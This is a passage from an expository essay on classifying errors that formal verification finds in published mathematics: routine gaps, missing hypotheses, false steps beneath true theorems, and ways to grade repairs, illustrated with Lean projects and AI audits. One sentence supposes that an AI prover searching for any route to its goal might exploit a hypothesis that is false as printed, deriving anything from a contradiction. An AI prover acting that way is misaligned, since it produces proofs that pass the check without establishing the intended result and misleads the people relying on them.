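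She and Wang had expected KAPPA to list the concavity as an unproved input. Instead, a reviewing agent derived it from Mathlib, and the final audit recorded it as a fair implicit step. The rules at the time allowed either classification, so an omission could disappear from the list of conditions just because Mathlib contained what was needed to prove it. Since version 1.3.2, KAPPA has listed as an input any fact that authors explicitly assert without argument, even when Mathlib can prove it, so that readers of the report can see that the paper gave no argument. The severity is the same under both rules, because a reader can fill this gap in a line.

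### How often formalizers find them

In a thread on the Isabelle mailing list with Paulson and colleagues, Manuel Eberl wrote that formalizing any non-trivial pen-and-paper proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases, and called this at most a slight exaggeration. Most of these problems are easy to fix, and people either don't care much about them or say they aren't really mistakes. Eberl thinks this is why they usually go unpublished. Even when a problem is less trivial, in his experience authors answer a polite email about it only about half the time.

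For a long time, formalizers seemed to find little besides routine gaps. Chow (2020), in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, recalls that a few years earlier there had seemed to be no convincing example of formalization exposing a significant error. Two recent cases had since persuaded him that it does happen.

The large projects are consistent with these accounts but provide few numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, formalizers found and filled several gaps in each of three proofs: those of the four colour theorem, the odd order theorem about finite groups, and the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into two regions.

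Peter Scholze asked for his own proof to be checked in the Liquid Tensor Experiment. He had worked out the difficult proof almost entirely in his head during one week in 2019 and wasn't certain afterwards that it was right, according to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*. In May 2021 a group of mathematicians finished formalizing the part he was least sure of, and it was correct. They finished formalizing the main theorem in July 2022, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022).

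Scholze answered the formalizers' questions about the proof as they worked. This helped the project, but it makes it harder to tell afterwards which gaps were routine. If an expert in the field can complete a step only after asking the author, the gap probably wasn't routine.

More recent projects keep better records. Lu and colleagues published a log of 25 notes on places where their formalization and the paper initially differed, and people ruled on each one. Some notes led to corrections to the theorem statement or the error bounds in its proof, and others led to repairs to the formalization. Lu and colleagues sort the corrections to the paper mainly into error bounds, boundary cases and side conditions. These categories identify what was wrong but not how serious it was, so counting the routine gaps would require reading each note.

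Formalization reports can also use "gap" for worse defects. *Ripple* (2026), which describes a Lean framework for computing with chemical reaction networks, reports "genuine gaps" in constructions from published work, and adds that every published theorem was correct. But some of these gaps came with explicit counterexamples. A reader can't fill in a false step, so these gaps belong in a more serious class.

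Formalizers seldom publish the routine gaps they find, so there is no good baseline for how many a human-written paper contains. That formalization found "something wrong" with an AI-written paper is therefore weak evidence about its quality, since the same would probably be true of a human-written paper of similar difficulty.

### When a prover's success decides the label

A step that an AI prover closes quickly may still have been hard for the intended readers. The prover's speed measures its own ability, so it is not a good reason to call the step routine.

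Mao and colleagues' work on Euclid shows how much a count of gaps can depend on the tools. Their script tried to prove the assumptions behind each sentence with automated procedures, and marked a gap whenever these failed. This produced 33 gaps in 92 propositions, besides 17 of other kinds and two wrong cross-references in the translation. With stronger procedures, the script would have marked fewer gaps. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that whether an omission is large enough to count is "inherently subjective".

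Automation can also replace an argument without anyone noticing. In the earlier formalization of Euclid, a single command often replaced many of his sentences, possibly with a different argument. The command could have succeeded even if one of those sentences had been unjustified. Its success is therefore no reason to call the original step routine, whether or not the replacement counts as a silent repair.

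This will get worse as provers improve. A system that can solve open problems can probably close almost any true step in an ordinary paper, so its success shows only that the step is true, which is one of the four conditions. Treating that success as proof that a gap is routine means using the definition that Hamami rejected, under which nothing is a gap as long as a formal derivation exists.

It is safest to choose the label before looking at the Lean proof. Two people from the paper's intended readership can each write out the missing step from the printed text. If they produce much the same argument, without needing a new idea or changing a later statement, the gap is routine. If this test is impractical, the classifier can check how the Lean proof fills the gap. A short argument from facts already in the paper supports calling the gap routine, while an auxiliary construction that the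 paper never mentions counts against it.

### Steps that only look routine

Phrases such as "by symmetry" and "clearly" show that the writer thought a step was routine, but the writer may be wrong. Suppose a proof that a² + ab ≥ 2b² for all positive numbers a and b begins, "Without loss of generality, let a ≥ b." Then a² ≥ b² and ab ≥ b², and adding these gives the claim. But swapping a and b changes the claim, so the case a < b needs its own argument. No such argument exists, because the claim is false when a = 1 and b = 2, where a² + ab is 3 and 2b² is 8.

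The agents in *LeanMarathon* found a less obvious case in the published proof behind their Erdős–Graham run. The proof chooses an index R, and then the largest index P below R at which the bound aₙ ≥ eⁿ fails. It then uses the bound at every index from P + 1 to R + 1. But the choice of P guarantees the bound only for indices strictly between P and R, so R and R + 1 need a separate reason. *LeanMarathon* describes this step as the analytic heart of the general theorem, even though the two missing indices look like bookkeeping.

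A paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples from complicated probability distributions, calls a corollary "a direct consequence" of a theorem. One of the theorem's conditions limits how fast a gradient may grow. The corollary covers a family of cases indexed by a number β, and a reader who trusts the phrase will assume that the whole family satisfies that condition. When She and Wang ran KAPPA on the paper, it proved in Lean that the condition fails exactly when β is between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.585). A reader who tried β = 3 or β = 4 would have found nothing wrong. The paper's correction, posted seven years later, describes the same range.

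## Missing hypotheses and edge cases

Unlike a routine gap, a missing hypothesis makes the printed statement false, often with a counterexample that fits on one line. Yet specialists who see the counterexample tend to say that nothing is really wrong with the theorem. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) distinguishes small mistakes, like a missing hypothesis, from more serious ones, like a theorem that is false as stated. Taken literally, these overlap, because a theorem that lacks a hypothesis it needs is false as stated. Mathematicians still hear a difference because they judge a theorem by what its authors meant. Anyone sorting defects therefore needs evidence of that meaning, since otherwise every error could be excused by saying that the authors obviously meant something true.

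### Fifty theorems from the *Annals*

The best figures on this class come from AnnalsChallenge, a set of Lean theorem statements taken from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) started with the 207 papers that the journal published between 2020 and mid-2026, excluding retractions and corrections. They identified each paper's main result and rated how hard it would be to state in Lean, from 1 if Mathlib already had every definition to 5 if the definitions alone would be a major research project. They began with the easiest statements while trying to cover many subjects. The final 50 include 36 of the 40 papers rated 1, 11 of the 37 rated 2, 3 of the 56 rated 3, and none of the 74 rated 4 or 5.

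The team wrote the statements by hand over ten months and then reviewed each one in depth, looking for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and departures from the paper. They then ran three AI audits on every file, first with Claude Fable 5, then GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again, and people checked the findings. In the prompt, they suggested testing definitions on special cases and invited any easy disproof of the formal statement, which is a good way to find forgotten boundary cases.

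The audits found no mathematically significant errors in 32 papers. In 7, the paper omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. In the remaining 11, the mistake was in the team's own formalization. Experts had therefore mistranslated more of these statements than the audits found to be wrong in print, even after a review meant to catch such mistakes.

An appendix lists ten slips in nine papers. Human reviewers had already caught two of them, and the other eight are in the seven papers from the AI audit. One of the two that reviewers caught is a typo. Alexander Smith's paper on algebraic integers defines a constant as the "least real number" in a set that has no lower bound. The word should be "greatest", as another paper he co-wrote confirms. No hypothesis is missing, so a tally should list this slip separately as a misprint. The other is in a theorem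 by Alex Cohen about two sets, which must be measurable, meaning roughly that they have a well-defined size. The printed theorem omits this condition, but Cohen confirmed to the team that he intended it.

The figures cover the statements of main theorems, not the lemmas or proofs behind them. The sample also favours theorems that are easy to state in Lean. Number theory accounts for 20 of the 50, while the sample includes only 2 of the 29 papers on partial differential equations. Both limits matter when using 7 in 50 as a baseline for human work.

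### Three short counterexamples

The theorem of Frankston, Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds*, is about random subsets of a finite set X. Put each element into the subset with probability p. A family F of subsets is increasing if adding elements to a member always gives another member. Its threshold p_c is the value of p at which the random subset has an even chance of belonging to F. The theorem gives an upper bound that holds for every increasing family:

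p_c ≤ K · q_f · log ℓ

Here K is a universal constant, q_f is a fairly simple lower bound on the threshold, and ℓ is the size of the largest minimal member of F. A member is minimal if it contains no smaller member.

Let X have one element, and let F = {X}. The random subset belongs to F with probability p, so the threshold is 1/2. The only minimal member of F has one element, so ℓ = 1 and log ℓ = 0. The inequality in the theorem then becomes 1/2 ≤ 0, whatever the value of K.

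Most of the proof still works when ℓ = 1, even though the statement fails. The proof first replaces ℓ by a larger number of comparable size and bounds the threshold using the logarithm of that number. When ℓ = 1, this still shows that p_c is at most a constant times q_f. The argument fails only at the end, where it bounds the logarithm of the larger number by a constant multiple of log ℓ, which is zero when ℓ = 1.

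The second counterexample is to a theorem in Brändén and Huh's *Lorentzian polynomials* (2019), which identifies the Lorentzian polynomials with the limits of strictly Lorentzian ones and allows the number of variables to be zero. In degree 2, a polynomial is strictly Lorentzian if its Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, is nonsingular and has exactly one positive eigenvalue. With no variables, the Hessian is a 0 × 0 matrix, which has no eigenvalues, so there are no strictly Lorentzian polynomials and no limits of them. But the zero polynomial is Lorentzian under the paper's definition, so the theorem is false in this case. The Lean version requires at least one variable.

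The third case involves objects that people do study. Bhargava's *Galois groups of random integer polynomials and van der Waerden's Conjecture* (2021) counts polynomials of degree n with leading coefficient 1 and other coefficients that are whole numbers between −H and H. Most have the largest possible Galois group, Sₙ, which contains every permutation of the roots. His main theorem is that the number of exceptions is at most a constant times Hⁿ⁻¹.

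For n = 2, the exceptions are the quadratics that factor as (x + r)(x + s) with r and s whole numbers. The constant term rs has to lie between −H and H. For each s from 1 to H there are about H/s positive choices of r, so the number of pairs is about

H + H/2 + H/3 + … + H/H,

which grows like H log H. Counting each quadratic twice, as this does, changes the total by a factor of at most 2. The number of exceptions therefore eventually exceeds any constant times H, and the theorem fails for quadratics.

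*Enumerative Galois theory for cubics and quartics* (2018) gives a formula for the number of polynomials of degree n that factor. The formula contains the sum 1 + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1/3ⁿ⁻¹ + …, which is finite for n ≥ 3 but infinite for n = 2. Quadratics behave differently from all higher degrees, so applying the theorem to them would give a wrong answer, not just a meaningless one.

### Finding out what the authors meant

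The first place to look for the intended range is the rest of the paper. Bhargava's abstract doesn't exclude n = 2, since it announces a proof "for all degrees n" and describes the conjecture as already known for n ≤ 4. But his introduction quotes an older bound by van der Waerden that divides by n − 2, which is undefined for quadratics. When he derives the theorem, he gives a constant that the argument needs for n = 3, for n = 4 and 5, and for n ≥ 6, but not for n = 2. Other work in the field uses the same range. *Towards van der Waerden's conjecture* (2021), for example, describes the cubic and quartic cases as the ones its authors had recently settled. This evidence leaves little doubt that the theorem was meant to start at n = 3.

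Sometimes the missing condition appears elsewhere in the paper. One slip on Browning and colleagues' list is in a theorem about families of functions. Every function in the family must vanish at the origin, but the theorem omits this condition, although the abstract and a later corollary both mention it.

Later papers also provide evidence, though it is weaker than the original text because a later author may have noticed the slip and corrected it. In *A Proof of the Kahn-Kalai Conjecture* (2022), Park and Pham define ℓ as the size of the largest minimal member or 2, whichever is greater. *A Log-Star Comparison Between Expectation Threshold and Fractional Expectation Threshold* (Fang and Wang, 2026) does the same, and *Thresholds and expectation thresholds for larger p* (2023) explicitly requires ℓ ≥ 2. These definitions do show that specialists now work with a version that avoids the bad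 case.

The two repairs differ for families with ℓ = 1. Requiring ℓ ≥ 2 excludes these families, while replacing ℓ by 2 keeps them, and the original proof covers them. The Lean version of *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds* requires ℓ ≥ 2 and includes a note explaining that the condition isn't in the paper and why the theorem needs it.

When the text leaves doubt, someone should ask the authors. Browning and colleagues did this for the issues they found in manual review, asking whether the added condition changed the meaning or correctness of the intended result. Twelve mathematicians answered questions about their work. It is better to ask authors what range they had in mind before showing them the counterexample, because afterwards almost anyone will say they never meant to include it.

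An author can also be wrong about whether the added condition is enough. A Lean proof of the corrected statement would show that the condition is enough. By October 2, 2026, people and companies had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements in AnnalsChallenge.

Some omissions are not defects in the paper, because every reader in the field supplies the condition, as with Green's question about large N. Browning and colleagues were surprised by how often authors leave such things unsaid, including whether a function is measurable and which definition of the Fourier transform they are using. If every analyst would assume that Cohen's sets are measurable, his theorem has no defect. The thresholds theorem is different, because its wording, "every finite X and increasing" family, includes families with ℓ = 1. Brändén and Huh likewise explicitly allow zero variables. A strict tally could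 therefore have fewer than ten entries from the same appendix.

### How much is lost, and who needs it

Adding enough conditions can make any false statement true, so it also matters how much of the original claim survives. One of the short papers that She and Wang wrote to test KAPPA contains the lemma that p(1 − p)/n ≤ p/(4n) for every p in the unit interval. For positive p, dividing both sides by p/n leaves 1 − p ≤ 1/4, so the inequality holds only when p is at least 3/4. Adding "for p ≥ 3/4" would make the lemma true but exclude three quarters of the range. Nothing in the lemma suggests that this restriction was intended, so the error is a false claim rather than a missing hypothesis.

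KAPPA found several relatively harmless omissions in a published paper on stochastic dominance, a way of comparing random variables by how likely they are to exceed each level. (The paper's main proof also had a failed induction, which its authors later corrected.) The paper's definitions of two classes of heavy-tailed distributions require F(0) = 0, where F(x) is the probability that the variable is at most x, so the variable must be positive with probability 1. Three later results give tests for membership in these classes but don't repeat this condition. A variable that always equals 0 passes these tests, but it is in neither class because F(0) = 1.

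The condition is in the definitions, the only lost case She and Wang report is a constant, and the paper's main result doesn't depend on it. Another proposition, whose first Lean draft KAPPA's reviewer rejected, needs the variable to be non-degenerate, meaning it doesn't take a single value with probability 1. She and Wang checked these findings by hand and judged them correct but minor.

The journal version adds the condition F(0) = 0 to two of the three results and leaves the third unchanged. According to Castillo-Ramirez, mathematicians seldom correct such errors publicly, and the corrections are passed on informally among specialists. Readers outside the field may never learn of them.

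A lost case does more damage when a later argument needs it. Tao (2023), in *A Maclaurin type inequality*, studies averages of products of n real numbers and proves that if two consecutive averages are small, later ones are small too. An early step replaces the exponent k/(2(n − k)), for k = 1 or 2, by the larger expression

½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)).

At n = 3 and k = 2, the denominator n − k − 1 is 0 and the expression is infinite. Tao noticed this only when he formalized the paper himself in Lean and had to prove that n − 3 is positive, knowing only that n is greater than 2.

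An infinite upper bound is useless, though not exactly false. (It would be false under Lean's conventions, where 2/0 and the logarithm of 0 are both 0, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0.) Tao (2023) called the error a "small (but non-trivial) bug". He couldn't exclude n = 3, because the estimate he was proving has to cover it. The corrected paper requires n ≥ 4 for this step and handles small n with a cruder bound. The main theorem still holds, and Tao finished formalizing it after about a hundred hours of work over a month.

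This is still a missing edge case, since the step holds once n ≥ 4 is assumed and the theorem is true. But fixing it took more than adding a few words, so the log should record whether any later step relied on the excluded case.

Omitting a hypothesis can be harmless to readers but still make a formal result worthless, because a formal proof can use the case that the hypothesis would have excluded. If someone copied the thresholds theorem as printed, without ℓ ≥ 2, and used it as one of KAPPA's named hypotheses, the one-element example would turn that hypothesis into 1/2 ≤ 0, from which a prover could derive anything. A mathematician would never use the theorem this way, but an AI prover searching for any route to its goal might.

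### Where a missing condition becomes a false theorem

The same dominance paper contains two theorems whose errors are harder to excuse, both involving a class of random variables called InvSub. For a random variable X, let G(s) be the probability that X exceeds 1/s. Apart from the condition at zero, X is in the class if G is subadditive, meaning G(s + t) is never more than G(s) + G(t).

One theorem applies a function h to a variable X in the class. The theorem fails if h is zero near the origin, as with h(x) = max(x − 1, 0). If X has the distribution F(x) = x/(1 + x), it is at most 1 half the time, so h(X) equals 0 half the time and breaks the condition F(0) = 0. She and Wang regard this as minor too. The failing condition is familiar, but the repair must exclude a family of functions instead of a single constant.

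The other theorem claims that every nonnegative "super-Pareto" variable is InvSub. KAPPA's counterexample is the super-Pareto variable X = Z + 1, where Z exceeds z with probability 1/z for every z ≥ 1. X exceeds 2 with probability 1, so G(1/2) = 1. It exceeds 4 only when Z exceeds 3, which has probability 1/3, so G(1/4) = 1/3. G(1/2) is therefore greater than G(1/4) + G(1/4), so G is not subadditive.

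Adding any positive number c to Z, not just 1, gives a counterexample. The variable Z + c exceeds 1 + c with probability 1, and exceeds 2(1 + c) with probability 1/(2 + c). Twice the second probability is 2/(2 + c), which is less than 1 however small c is, so the theorem fails for an entire family of ordinary distributions.

She and Wang suggest that the authors presumably meant distributions that start at zero, without a positive probability of being exactly zero. That may be right, but the printed proof suggests that the authors mistakenly believed the general statement. The step that fails assumes that shifting a variable makes no difference, and uses this to reduce the general case to one that starts at zero. The authors would not have needed this reduction if they had only meant to cover that case.

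On that reading, no intended condition saves the theorem. The defect is then a false intermediate claim, because the paper's main result doesn't depend on the theorem. If the theorem were the main result, the defect would be a false main claim. On She and Wang's reading, it is a missing hypothesis. The counterexample is consistent with both readings, so the log should include the label, the evidence about intention, and the range of cases lost.

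## False steps beneath true theorems

The main theorem of the dominance paper is true, although its printed proof depends on a false inequality. This is possible because an argument from a false premise can reach either a true or a false conclusion.

A lemma in one of the short papers that She and Wang wrote to test KAPPA states, in simplified notation, that uv/(u + v) is at most the smaller of two positive numbers u and v. This is true because u/(u + v) and v/(u + v) are both less than 1. The printed proof, however, relies on the false claim that the harmonic mean, 2uv/(u + v), is at most the smaller number. The harmonic mean of 1 and 3, for example, is 3/2, which is greater than 1. Halving both sides of the false claim gives a bound of *half* the smaller number, which is stronger than the lemma needs. KAPPA proved in Lean that this stronger bound holds only when u = v.

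### Why these errors last

Mathematicians often discover that a theorem is false when they apply it to an example, or combine it with another theorem, and get an impossible answer. This never happens with a true theorem, however bad its proof is. The writer Gwern Branwen gives an example in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*. Newton solved a probability problem both by enumerating the cases and by a more abstract argument. The abstract argument was completely wrong, but it gave the same answer as the correct enumeration, and readers missed the error for more than 250 years.

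People who use a theorem usually need only its conclusion, so they have little reason to work through the proof. Referees have more reason, but they may not check every step either. *Proof errors*, Bernstein's list of published mistakes, quotes a 2014 warning from the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky that a difficult technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it resembles arguments known to be correct.

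Some proofs also have very few readers. In 2015 Ronald Solomon, who had studied the classification of finite simple groups throughout his career, told Scientific American that he didn't know whether anyone had read the whole proof. He and three colleagues, all in their sixties or early seventies, may have been the only living people who understood it.

A published correction can leave other false steps in place. One of the published papers She and Wang checked, about comparing probability forecasts, contained a false proposition that its authors corrected in 2022. KAPPA also found a false step in each of two earlier proofs in the same section. One of these steps is the claim that a certain quantity lies strictly between 0 and 1, although the theorem allows a case in which it equals 0. Both theorems are true, and the corrected version keeps both proofs unchanged.

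### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, in which any two combine to give another and each can be undone. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen families called groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

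Much of that proof concerns involutions, which are non-identity elements whose square is the identity. In 1963 Feit and Thompson proved that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements, so each of these groups contains an involution. Following a strategy that Richard Brauer proposed in 1954, mathematicians tried to identify a simple group from the centralizers of its involutions. The centralizer of an involution is the set of elements that commute with it.

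The Unbalanced Group Theorem, which classifies unbalanced finite groups, deals with a complication in this strategy. Cook (2026) gives the definitions in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. For any finite group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A subgroup is normal if conjugating it by any element of the group leaves it unchanged.) G is unbalanced if it has an involution t with centralizer C such that O(C) is not contained in O(G).

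The alternating group A₇, which consists of the even permutations of seven objects, is unbalanced. Let t swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. A permutation that commutes with t can't send 1, 2, 3 or 4 to 5, 6 or 7, so the three cyclic rotations of 5, 6 and 7 form a normal subgroup of odd order in the centralizer of t. But A₇ is simple, so O(A₇) contains only the identity. In A₅, the centralizer of the same t has four elements, so its only subgroup of odd order is the identity. Every involution in A₅ has this form, so A₅ is balanced.

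Over 24 days in 2026, engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents in formalizing the whole classification of finite simple groups, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents followed the original proof but took an "alternative route" around the published 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The 1986 proof depends on an assertion to which the Axiom team found counterexamples.

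Axiom's mathematicians then wrote a new proof and formalized the version of the theorem for simple groups. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* describes the proof as a different argument that draws on work Solomon published in 1976 and tracks how the simple pieces of subgroups relate to one another. By Axiom's account, other published proofs of the theorem remain valid, so the error never threatened the classification.

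The Lean proof shows that this version of the theorem is true, but not that the 1986 proof is wrong. That depends on whether the counterexamples satisfy every condition in the printed text. Axiom consulted several group theorists whose own work is part of the classification. They were well placed to notice a misreading, though a check by people outside the project would be stronger evidence.

The defect in the 1986 proof was the most substantial of 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record. Axiom describes most of the other problems it found as minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and dropped hypotheses. Самойлова (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, a report on the Russian science site N + 1, says the 34 include statements with counterexamples. Bernstein credits Axiom with counterexamples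 to more than 30 published claims. If most of those claims are among the 34, nearly all the noteworthy deviations are false statements rather than missing arguments.

As with the false lemma on sample variance, the counterexamples don't determine which class each error belongs to. Some of these statements may need only a condition that their authors plainly intended. Others may be the main theorems of their own papers, even though each is only one step in the classification. Axiom's division into minor and noteworthy doesn't determine the class either, so whoever classifies the errors has to go through the errata one by one.

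Quanta Magazine's figure of 96 errors, all minor and correctable according to Axiom, needs careful interpretation for the same reason. "Minor" may be a fair description of their effect on the classification, but replacing the 1986 argument took a separate paper.

### A reversed sign in an induction

The error in the dominance paper is small enough to explain in full. Let X be a random variable in the paper's heavy-tailed class, and let S be a weighted average of n independent copies of X, with positive weights that add up to 1. The main theorem is that S is at least as likely as X to exceed any level x. If X is a loss, this means that spreading exposure over several independent risks of this kind doesn't make large losses any less likely.

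The proof is by induction on n. Let θ be the weight of the last copy Xₙ, so that S = θXₙ + (1 − θ)Y, where Y is a weighted average of the other copies. By the induction hypothesis, Y is at least as likely as X to exceed any level. Let F(x) be the probability that X is at most x, and write

a = F(x), b = F(x/θ), c = F(x/(1 − θ)).

All the variables are positive, so S exceeds x if θXₙ alone exceeds x, if (1 − θ)Y alone does, or if Xₙ and Y are both greater than x. Suppose first that Y has the same distribution as X. None of the three happens with probability bc − (b − a)(c − a), which equals a(b + c) − a². At least one of them therefore happens with probability

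L = 1 − a(b + c) + a².

Making Y larger can only raise this probability, so S exceeds x with probability at least L.

The paper's argument is sound up to a line equivalent to this one. The same quantity can also be written as

L = (1 − b) + (1 − c) − (1 − a)(1 + a − b − c).

The authors dropped the last term and claimed that S exceeds x with probability at least (1 − b) + (1 − c). The defining inequality of the class ensures that 1 + a − b − c is never negative, so the last term can only reduce the total, and dropping it can make the lower bound too large.

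She and Wang give an example in which the claimed lower bound on a probability exceeds 1. Suppose that X exceeds z with probability 1/z for every z ≥ 1. Take three equal weights and x = 1/2. Then x/θ = 3/2 and x/(1 − θ) = 3/4, so the bound is 2/3 + 1 = 5/3.

KAPPA's repair skips the false bound and compares L directly with 1 − a, the probability that X exceeds x:

L − (1 − a) = a(1 + a − b − c) ≥ 0.

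So S exceeds x with probability at least L, which is at least 1 − a, and the theorem follows. The inequality that makes the printed step wrong also proves the theorem. She and Wang checked the repair by hand and note that it is shorter than the new induction step in the authors' correction. KAPPA later checked that correction and found it "correct as written".

The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts led to three withdrawals, while this one takes a single line of algebra to repair.

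### Two doubtful cases

Roby's lemma on divided powers probably belongs in this class, but the evidence is incomplete. In ordinary algebra one can divide xⁿ by n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In arithmetic modulo a prime, n! becomes zero once n is large enough, so the division is impossible. Divided powers are operations that follow the rules xⁿ/n! would have followed. Bernstein's list records that in December 2024 Kevin Buzzard described an error found that year in the proof of Lemma 8 in a 1976 paper by Norbert Roby, and the lemma itself "seems to be false".

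Classifying this as a false intermediate claim requires a counterexample to the lemma and a sound proof of the results that Roby based on it. The word "seems" establishes neither, so the label should stay provisional until someone supplies both. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus also covered divided powers in an appendix to their 1978 book, and Buzzard indicated that this account has errors too. A second published treatment therefore needs to be checked before it can replace a broken proof.

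The proof of Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem appears to contain a gap, which is a milder error than a false step. Under the theorem, if two people start from the same probabilities and their current estimates for some event are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal. Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Axiom's system found a defect in the proof's foundations, but describes it as an assumption that Aumann stated and never proved. That description does not imply that the assumption is false.

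Scott Kominers, an economist who has taught the theorem dozens of times, asked his colleagues about the gap. They found the assumption sensible and took for granted that Aumann knew it. Their reaction suggests that the assumption is true, but the gap is routine only if such readers could write out the missing argument and would produce much the same one.

Anyone classifying errors shouldn't assume that a proof is wrong because it can't be formalized, although Axiom's founder, Carina Hong, told Fortune that Lean users have a saying: "Every time a proof cannot be formalized, the proof is wrong." In *LeanMarathon*'s run on two Erdős problems, an agent attributed only 6 of 32 obstacles to the paper being formalized.

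### Grading the repair

Repairing a false intermediate claim may require changing one number or developing new mathematics. A log of defects is more useful if it records which kind of repair was needed.

| Grade | What the repair changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changed constant | A number in a bound or condition | The corollary on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
| 2. Weaker lemma | A weaker, true claim replaces the false one, and the rest of the proof still works | The note on sample variance |
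| 3. New argument in the same style | A different argument replaces the false step, using methods that experts already know | The induction in the dominance paper |
| 4. New theorem | The repair needs a result that nobody had proved before | Possibly the Unbalanced Group Theorem |

The proof of the Monte Carlo corollary fails when β is between 2 and about 2.585, because a condition of the theorem it relies on doesn't hold there. The condition compares gradients at two distances from the origin, one twice the other, and requires the gradient to grow by a factor of at least 3. Doubling the distance multiplies the gradient by only about 2^(β − 1), which is less than 3 in this range. The authors' correction compares distances that differ by a factor of three instead. The gradient then grows by a factor of about 3^(β − 1), which is more than 3 whenever β is greater than 2, so the corollary holds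 as printed.

In the note on sample variance, replacing n with n − 1 in the false lemma gives a weaker lemma that is true and still proves the corollary. The change looks as small as the one in the Monte Carlo paper, but the sorter also has to check that the weaker bound is strong enough for the rest of the proof.

A weaker lemma in the Lean code is not by itself evidence that the paper's lemma was false. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's Lean proof with the papers behind it. Some intermediate results in the Lean proof covered only Frey curves, the special curves that the proof needs, although the papers state those results more generally. None of the differences Asher investigated established a mathematical error in the papers. A formalization of this kind may never check the general lemma, so a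 false lemma could go unnoticed even after Lean's kernel has accepted the final theorem.

Three kinds of evidence help to determine the grade. The most obvious is the length of the repair in ordinary prose. Lines of Lean are a poor measure because they also depend on what Mathlib already contains and how the agents write code. Axiom's formalization has about 2,900 lines per page of the original proof, more than twice the figure for the quantum complexity proof that Lu and colleagues formalized. The shortest known repair is the best one to use, because the authors' correction alone would make the damage to the dominance paper look greater than it was.

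The grade also depends on whether experts already knew the new ingredient. A short argument that uses a new idea raises the grade more than a page of routine estimates. For the Unbalanced Group Theorem, the evidence on this is mixed. Solomon's work appeared ten years before the flawed proof, which suggests that specialists had much of what they needed. But Axiom also reports that the formalization produced a new result in group theory that plays a role in the proof. The repair of the 1986 argument belongs in grade 4 if it needs that result, and in grade 3 if it needs only a new arrangement of Solomon's methods. The other valid proofs don't lower the grade, because they replace the 1986 proof without repairing it. But they limit the damage from the error, and the log should record them separately.

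The last kind of evidence is how many other results depended on the false step. Results that use only the theorem's conclusion are safe once someone has proved the theorem another way. One proposition in the dominance paper uses only the conclusion of the main theorem, and KAPPA reconnected it to the repaired version without redoing the proposition's proof. Results whose proofs repeat the false step need their own check. Bernstein lists a 1970 argument in complex analysis whose claim was itself false, and later papers reused the argument in generalizations before anyone noticed the flaw.

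Citations can overstate how much a later result depends on a flawed proof. In the test paper with the harmonic mean, a later corollary cites the lemma with the bad proof. KAPPA traced which hypotheses the corollary's Lean proof used and found that that proof didn't need the lemma.

### Do flawed proofs outnumber false theorems?

Branwen claims that flawed proofs of true theorems are "much more common" than false theorems, though he calls his evidence anecdotal. Richard Hamming reports that Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, said most new results in the papers reviewed were true but perhaps half the proofs were plainly wrong. Branwen also quotes a story by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota about the preparation of David Hilbert's collected papers. In it, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting the papers' many errors and could repair all of them without major changes to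 the theorems, except for a late attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis.

Other counts are harder to interpret. Bernstein quotes Leslie Lamport's count of 51 reviews by the mathematician George Bergman, who found errors in exactly a third of the papers. Lamport counted as an error any incorrect statement in a proof or a result that the author believed to be correct, so the figure combines the two kinds of error that Branwen wants to compare.

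Bernstein's own list seems to suggest the opposite, but lists of this kind favour spectacular failures. Apart from the classification and Roby's lemma, ten of its entries record what happened to the result. Six describe a counterexample or a successful attack on a supposedly secure system, four leave the result unproved, and none records that it turned out to be true. Counterexamples are more likely to be reported because they make publishable papers, whereas a formalizer who patches the proof of a true theorem may only email its author.

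The three published papers in She and Wang's study allow a more even comparison, though a small one. KAPPA recorded problems in 13 of the 23 results it checked. Six had a flawed argument but a conclusion that nobody refuted, three had a conclusion that a counterexample refuted, and four lacked a condition. Flawed proofs outnumber false statements six to three. If the results with missing conditions count as false, because they fail as printed, the ratio becomes six to seven. She and Wang chose these papers because their authors had published corrections, so the sample isn't representative.

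The 40 *Annals* theorems with accepted Lean proofs, some with a small condition added, give better evidence about how often main results are false. False main theorems are probably rare in that journal, at least among theorems that are easy to state in Lean. But the Lean proofs don't show how many of the printed proofs work, so they supply only half of the comparison.

Branwen's division of errors into two cases also leaves out unresolved claims, where a proof has failed and nobody has found another. If hundreds of people have used such a theorem, it is reasonable to assume it is true, since a false one would probably have contradicted another result by now. There is much less reason to assume this about a lemma that three people have read. Branwen's claim is probably right for well-known theorems, but nobody has good figures for the rest of the literature.

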